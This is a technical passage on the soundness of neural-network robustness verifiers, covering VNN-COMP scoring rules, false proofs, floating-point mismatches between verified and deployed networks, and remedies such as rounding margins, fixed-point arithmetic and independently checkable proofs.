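Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the certificates are true. If a verifier wrongly declares a share w of the test inputs robust, all that follows is

R ≥ C − w,

and w is usually unknown. Running the network confirms a counterexample but not an ordinary "proved" result, so a false proof usually comes to light only when another program finds a counterexample.

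### How the 2025 competition scored an answer

The annual verifier competition, VNN-COMP, regularly produces such contradictions because it runs many tools on the same problems. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for an undecided instance, and −150 for a wrong result. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark, a set of related instances, so that the best tool gets 100.

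Competition organisers usually don't know the true answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a counterexample. If running the network on that counterexample confirms the violation, the other tool's proof counts as wrong. If nobody submits a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points.

The penalty is severe when it applies. On a benchmark of 12 instances, the verifier CORA gave 11 right answers and one wrong one, and ended with −40 points. But if p is the chance that a "proved" answer is both wrong and exposed, that answer earns on average

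10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

which is positive whenever p is below 1/16. Guessing therefore pays on instances where other tools are unlikely to find a counterexample. The benchmark of vision transformers is an extreme case, because its proposers had removed the images that a long PGD attack could break. No tool found a counterexample to any of its 200 instances. A program that declared all of them proved would have earned 2,000 points, while the best tool earned 1,250 for 125 proofs. The proposers, the team behind α,β-CROWN, acknowledge that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

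### Results on two robustness benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks test image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet. Each benchmark has 200 instances, with a time limit of 100 seconds per instance. The table gives the results of the three tools that ranked highest overall.

| Benchmark and tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
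| CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN | 100 | 29 | 71 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT | 87 | 25 | 84 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100, PyRAT | 61 | 25 | 114 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, α,β-CROWN | 137 | 38 | 25 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, NeuralSAT | 116 | 37 | 46 | 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PyRAT | 68 | 35 | 97 | 0 |

The organisers' count of wrong results includes missing counterexample files, so NeuralSAT's five errors here need not all be false proofs.

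All the Tiny ImageNet instances use one network. If α,β-CROWN's results are correct, that network is robust on between 137 and 162 of the 200 instances (68.5% to 81%). The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 50% to 85.5%, but that interval combines two networks, each with half the instances.

Neither interval gives the certified accuracy of a model on its test set. To make the CIFAR-100 benchmark harder, its proposers left out images that plain CROWN could verify. They also kept only a small proportion (around 18%) of instances with known adversarial examples. They filtered Tiny ImageNet similarly. Leaving out easy proofs lowers the share of instances that a tool can prove, while leaving out easy counterexamples raises it.

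Suppose that CROWN can verify a share e of the full test set, and that the benchmark is a random sample from a remaining share h. Misclassified and easily broken images make up the rest. A tool that proves 68.5% of the benchmark would then have a certified accuracy of about

C = e + 0.685 × h.

C is about 45% when e = 35% and h = 15%, but about 36% when e = 5% and h = 45%. The benchmark result is the same in both cases, so recovering C requires knowing how many images the filter removed and why.

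### Proofs and counterexamples on the same instances

NNV, which the table above leaves out, reported the most CIFAR-100 proofs, 190 out of 200 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. These add up to 219 results on 200 instances, so at least 19 instances have both a reported proof and a counterexample. The certified accuracy is therefore 95%, higher than the 85.5% accuracy under attack, which is impossible for a sound verifier.

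Whether NNV lost points for this depended on a numerical tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues report scores under two rules. The exact rule requires a counterexample to violate the property when the organisers rerun it. The tolerant rule also accepts a counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.000001, because the same counterexample had sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware. NNV had no wrong results and took first place on the benchmark under the exact rule, but had 19 wrong results and scored −1,140 points under the tolerant rule.

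Oddly, both scorings credit α,β-CROWN with all 29 counterexamples. Under exact scoring, contradictory answers must therefore have earned points on at least 19 instances.

Results on SoundnessBench suggest that exact scoring was too lenient. The benchmark's developers built a counterexample into each of its 50 instances, so any "proved" result is false, and they made many of the counterexamples hard for PGD to find. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. Exact scoring gave points for all 30, while tolerant scoring penalised them all.

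Over the 16 benchmarks in the main part of the competition, the counts of wrong results were as follows.

| Tool | Exact scoring | Tolerant scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the most extreme values it finds don't violate it. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. On a sentence-classification benchmark of 1,080 instances, it was credited with 795 proofs (74%) under exact scoring. But α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 647 of the instances, so at most 433 (40%) could be robust.

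NNV can also use a sampling method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, but the competition report doesn't say which method NNV used on CIFAR-100. NNV took between 74 and 80 seconds on every instance it reported as proved, although the instances varied greatly in difficulty for the other tools. A fixed number of samples would explain the similar times. If NNV did use sampling, its 190 results belong in a separate column, like the other probabilistic certificates discussed earlier.

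The clean record of α,β-CROWN is some evidence that its 1,493 proofs are sound, but a false proof would have been contradicted only if another tool had found a counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples in SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. If an attack found them before the program computed any bounds, the benchmark tested the attack rather than the proofs. Better evidence comes from a benchmark that encodes logic formulas as networks, where the organisers knew every answer in advance. α,β-CROWN proved the 50 true properties there and refuted the 50 false ones. NeuralSAT and CORA did the same, but they also reported 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench, so a perfect result on one benchmark does not guarantee soundness on another.

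### Stricter checks in 2026

The 2026 competition kept the same scores but changed the test for counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tolerance changes the problem, because a property may hold exactly yet fail once its constraints are slightly relaxed. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed one.

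Under the new rules, the input of a counterexample must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample can show that another tool's proof is false. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but no other tool loses any. The rules now deliberately allow this, so tools can still contradict each other near the boundary without penalty. Ladner and colleagues concede that such borderline cases may change with the details of how the network is run.

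They also replaced the language the competition uses to state properties. The old one had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in subtle ways. A tool could therefore, in principle, correctly prove the wrong property. The new version has a formal grammar and shared parsing software.

One of the 13 tools, ACT, tests itself for errors by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing the results with its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds proves that there is an error. This test doesn't require another tool, but like any attack, it detects only the errors that its samples reach.

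### The network that runs

A correct proof may still be about a different function from the one a computer evaluates. Verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. In single precision, for example, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Double precision, which has more digits, gives 1.

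The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums across parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order on each run, so a deployed network can return different outputs for the same input.

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-valued network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. Researchers have mostly aimed for theoretical soundness, often by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

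Careful rounding doesn't guarantee that a verifier's bounds cover the result a device computes. In double precision, a verifier that computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 with careful rounding gets a range from 1 to 1, which is correct for real numbers, but a device that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds also cover the floating-point result if the verifier follows an order that produces the most extreme value. But they argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute, because long sums have a huge number of possible orders.

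As a result, C can exceed E even when the verifier is sound in theory, because C would describe the real-valued network while E would come from attacks on the floating-point one. This is like certifying a smoothed classifier and attacking its base classifier, except that here the two models share the same weights and the difference is easy to overlook.

### Ordinary networks and networks made to deceive

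Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that false certificates can occur on ordinary trained networks. They trained networks on PGD examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify. They then ran the networks with five implementations of the convolution layers, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. For each implementation, they found images that MIPVerify had certified as robust but that the implementation misclassified after an allowed perturbation.

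The starting images were natural photographs or digits, with brightness adjusted until the worst-case margin was barely above zero. Such images almost always exist because the scores change continuously with the input, so any path from an image with positive Φ to one with negative Φ contains images with Φ arbitrarily close to zero. The experiment proves that a complete verifier can issue false certificates for a network nobody has tampered with, but it doesn't show how often this happens on unselected images.

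It is also unclear how much of the error came from the deployed networks. The solver inside MIPVerify itself uses floating-point numbers and does not fully account for rounding, so some certificates may have been false even for the real-valued network.

Jia and Rinard also obtained wrong results from CROWN when they let the adversary choose the network as well as the input. Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on networks whose behaviour depends on features of the machine, such as the precision and order of its operations. These networks can pass verification as real-valued functions and behave differently once deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including theoretically sound ones.

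The two kinds of failure affect C very differently. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so w should be small unless many margins are close to zero. In a network made to deceive, the deployed behaviour can differ arbitrarily from the real-valued function, so C could be 100% even if the model that runs is robust on no input. A developer who verifies a network trained in-house mainly needs to worry about thin margins. Someone who uses verification to decide whether to accept a stranger's network, a case that Jia and Rinard describe, also needs protection against deception.

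### Allowing for rounding

One remedy is to require a wider margin. Suppose that every score of the deployed network stays within ν of the corresponding real-valued score, for all allowed inputs and all possible orders of operations. By the same argument as for a surrogate with residual bound τ, an input is robust for the deployed network if L is above 2ν. Hence

C(2ν) ≤ R of the deployed network.

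This lowers certified accuracy by the share of inputs with L between 0 and 2ν. If ν is 0.00001, for example, an input with L = 0.02 stays certified, and so does the input with the smallest margin mentioned earlier, 0.00028.

Finding a valid ν is harder. Comparing two implementations on test images is not enough, because ν has to cover the whole ball. Numerical analysis provides one for sums of products: in any order of addition, the rounding error is at most about

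n × u × (sum of the sizes of the n products),

where u is about 0.00000006 in single precision. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of size 0.05, the products add up to at most 39.2, so the error is at most about 0.002. Later layers magnify it by their norms, just as in the formula for τ. Nine more layers of norm 3 would raise the guaranteed limit to about 36, which would leave practically every input undecided. Actual errors are usually far smaller because many of the roundings cancel, but a proof cannot rely on that.

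A computed ν might therefore barely lower C on a shallow network but reduce it to zero on a deep one. Tighter analysis could help, as it did for differences between pruned networks. Some implementations also compute convolutions with faster methods that don't add up the products directly and need a separate error bound. Jia and Rinard note that nobody had yet studied how well existing rounding bounds extend to these methods.

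A valid ν computed from the network's weights protects against deception because ν must be large if rounding can substantially change the network's behaviour. The verifier then leaves the affected inputs undecided instead of falsely certifying them. A fixed tolerance such as 0.0001 would be simpler, and probably adequate for many ordinary networks, but it does not provide this protection.

Sound rounding inside the verifier makes L a true lower bound for the real-valued network. It lowers L very slightly, so C loses only inputs whose bounds were barely positive. PyRAT's developers say that the tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. For the deployed network, a verifier needs both sound rounding and the threshold 2ν, because each covers an error that the other does not.

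**Fixed-point arithmetic** removes the mismatch. A fixed-point network stores its values as whole numbers with a common scale. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order, as long as they don't exceed the largest number the hardware can hold. A suitably specified network therefore gives the same answer on every device, and a proof about it applies directly to the model that runs. Jia and Rinard, and also Szász and colleagues, mention networks of this general kind as a way to avoid the mismatch.

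The disadvantage is that the fixed-point network is a new model with its own clean accuracy, C and R, and coarser numbers can lower all three. The binarized networks from the section on exact verification are an extreme case. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far lower than that of the best floating-point networks, although the architectures also differed. Eight-bit numbers would probably reduce accuracy much less than one-bit numbers, but the verifier would still have to model every rounding step.

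### Proofs that a second program can check

None of these remedies helps if the verifier has a bug. A more general solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check.

The earlier example with margin 1 − |x| and radius 0.8, split at x = 0, shows what such a proof might contain. On the right half, the margin is 1 − x, so a counterexample would need x ≥ 1. But the ball requires x ≤ 0.8, which would give 0.8 ≥ 1, a contradiction. On the left half, the same argument works with −x in place of x. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole ball and that each ends in a contradiction. It can use exact fractions and doesn't need information about how the verifier chose the split.

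For a ReLU network, the proof is a tree of such splits. Each leaf has a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. Checking one leaf takes far less computation than finding the right splits, but the proof for a hard input may have millions of leaves.

When a checker tests each proof, only inputs whose proofs pass count towards C. Inputs with false proofs become undecided. Some true certificates may also be lost, because the multipliers contain rounding errors or the check takes too long. C can therefore fall but not rise, and w drops to zero unless the checker itself is wrong. Alternatively, someone could prove once that the verifier's code is correct. That would avoid checking each input, but it would be difficult for a large program that changes every year.

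Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a long-term goal of the competition. They cite a growing body of research on generating and checking such proofs, including 2025 work by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer. The 2026 rules still required evidence only for counterexamples.

Solvers for logic problems give a rough idea of how much checking proofs reduces performance. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered its parallel solver Mallob in that year's SAT competition, along with a variant that checked proofs as it ran. The variant did markedly worse overall but gave extremely high confidence in its results. It also used a different underlying solver, so the checking may account for only part of the difference.

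The case for checking proofs independently is getting stronger as verifiers become quicker to write. The developers of vibecheck, which took second place in the 2026 competition, wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If each proof were checked independently, users would not need to trust the verifier that produced it. They would still need the threshold 2ν or fixed-point arithmetic, because a checked proof about real numbers does not cover rounding in the deployed network.
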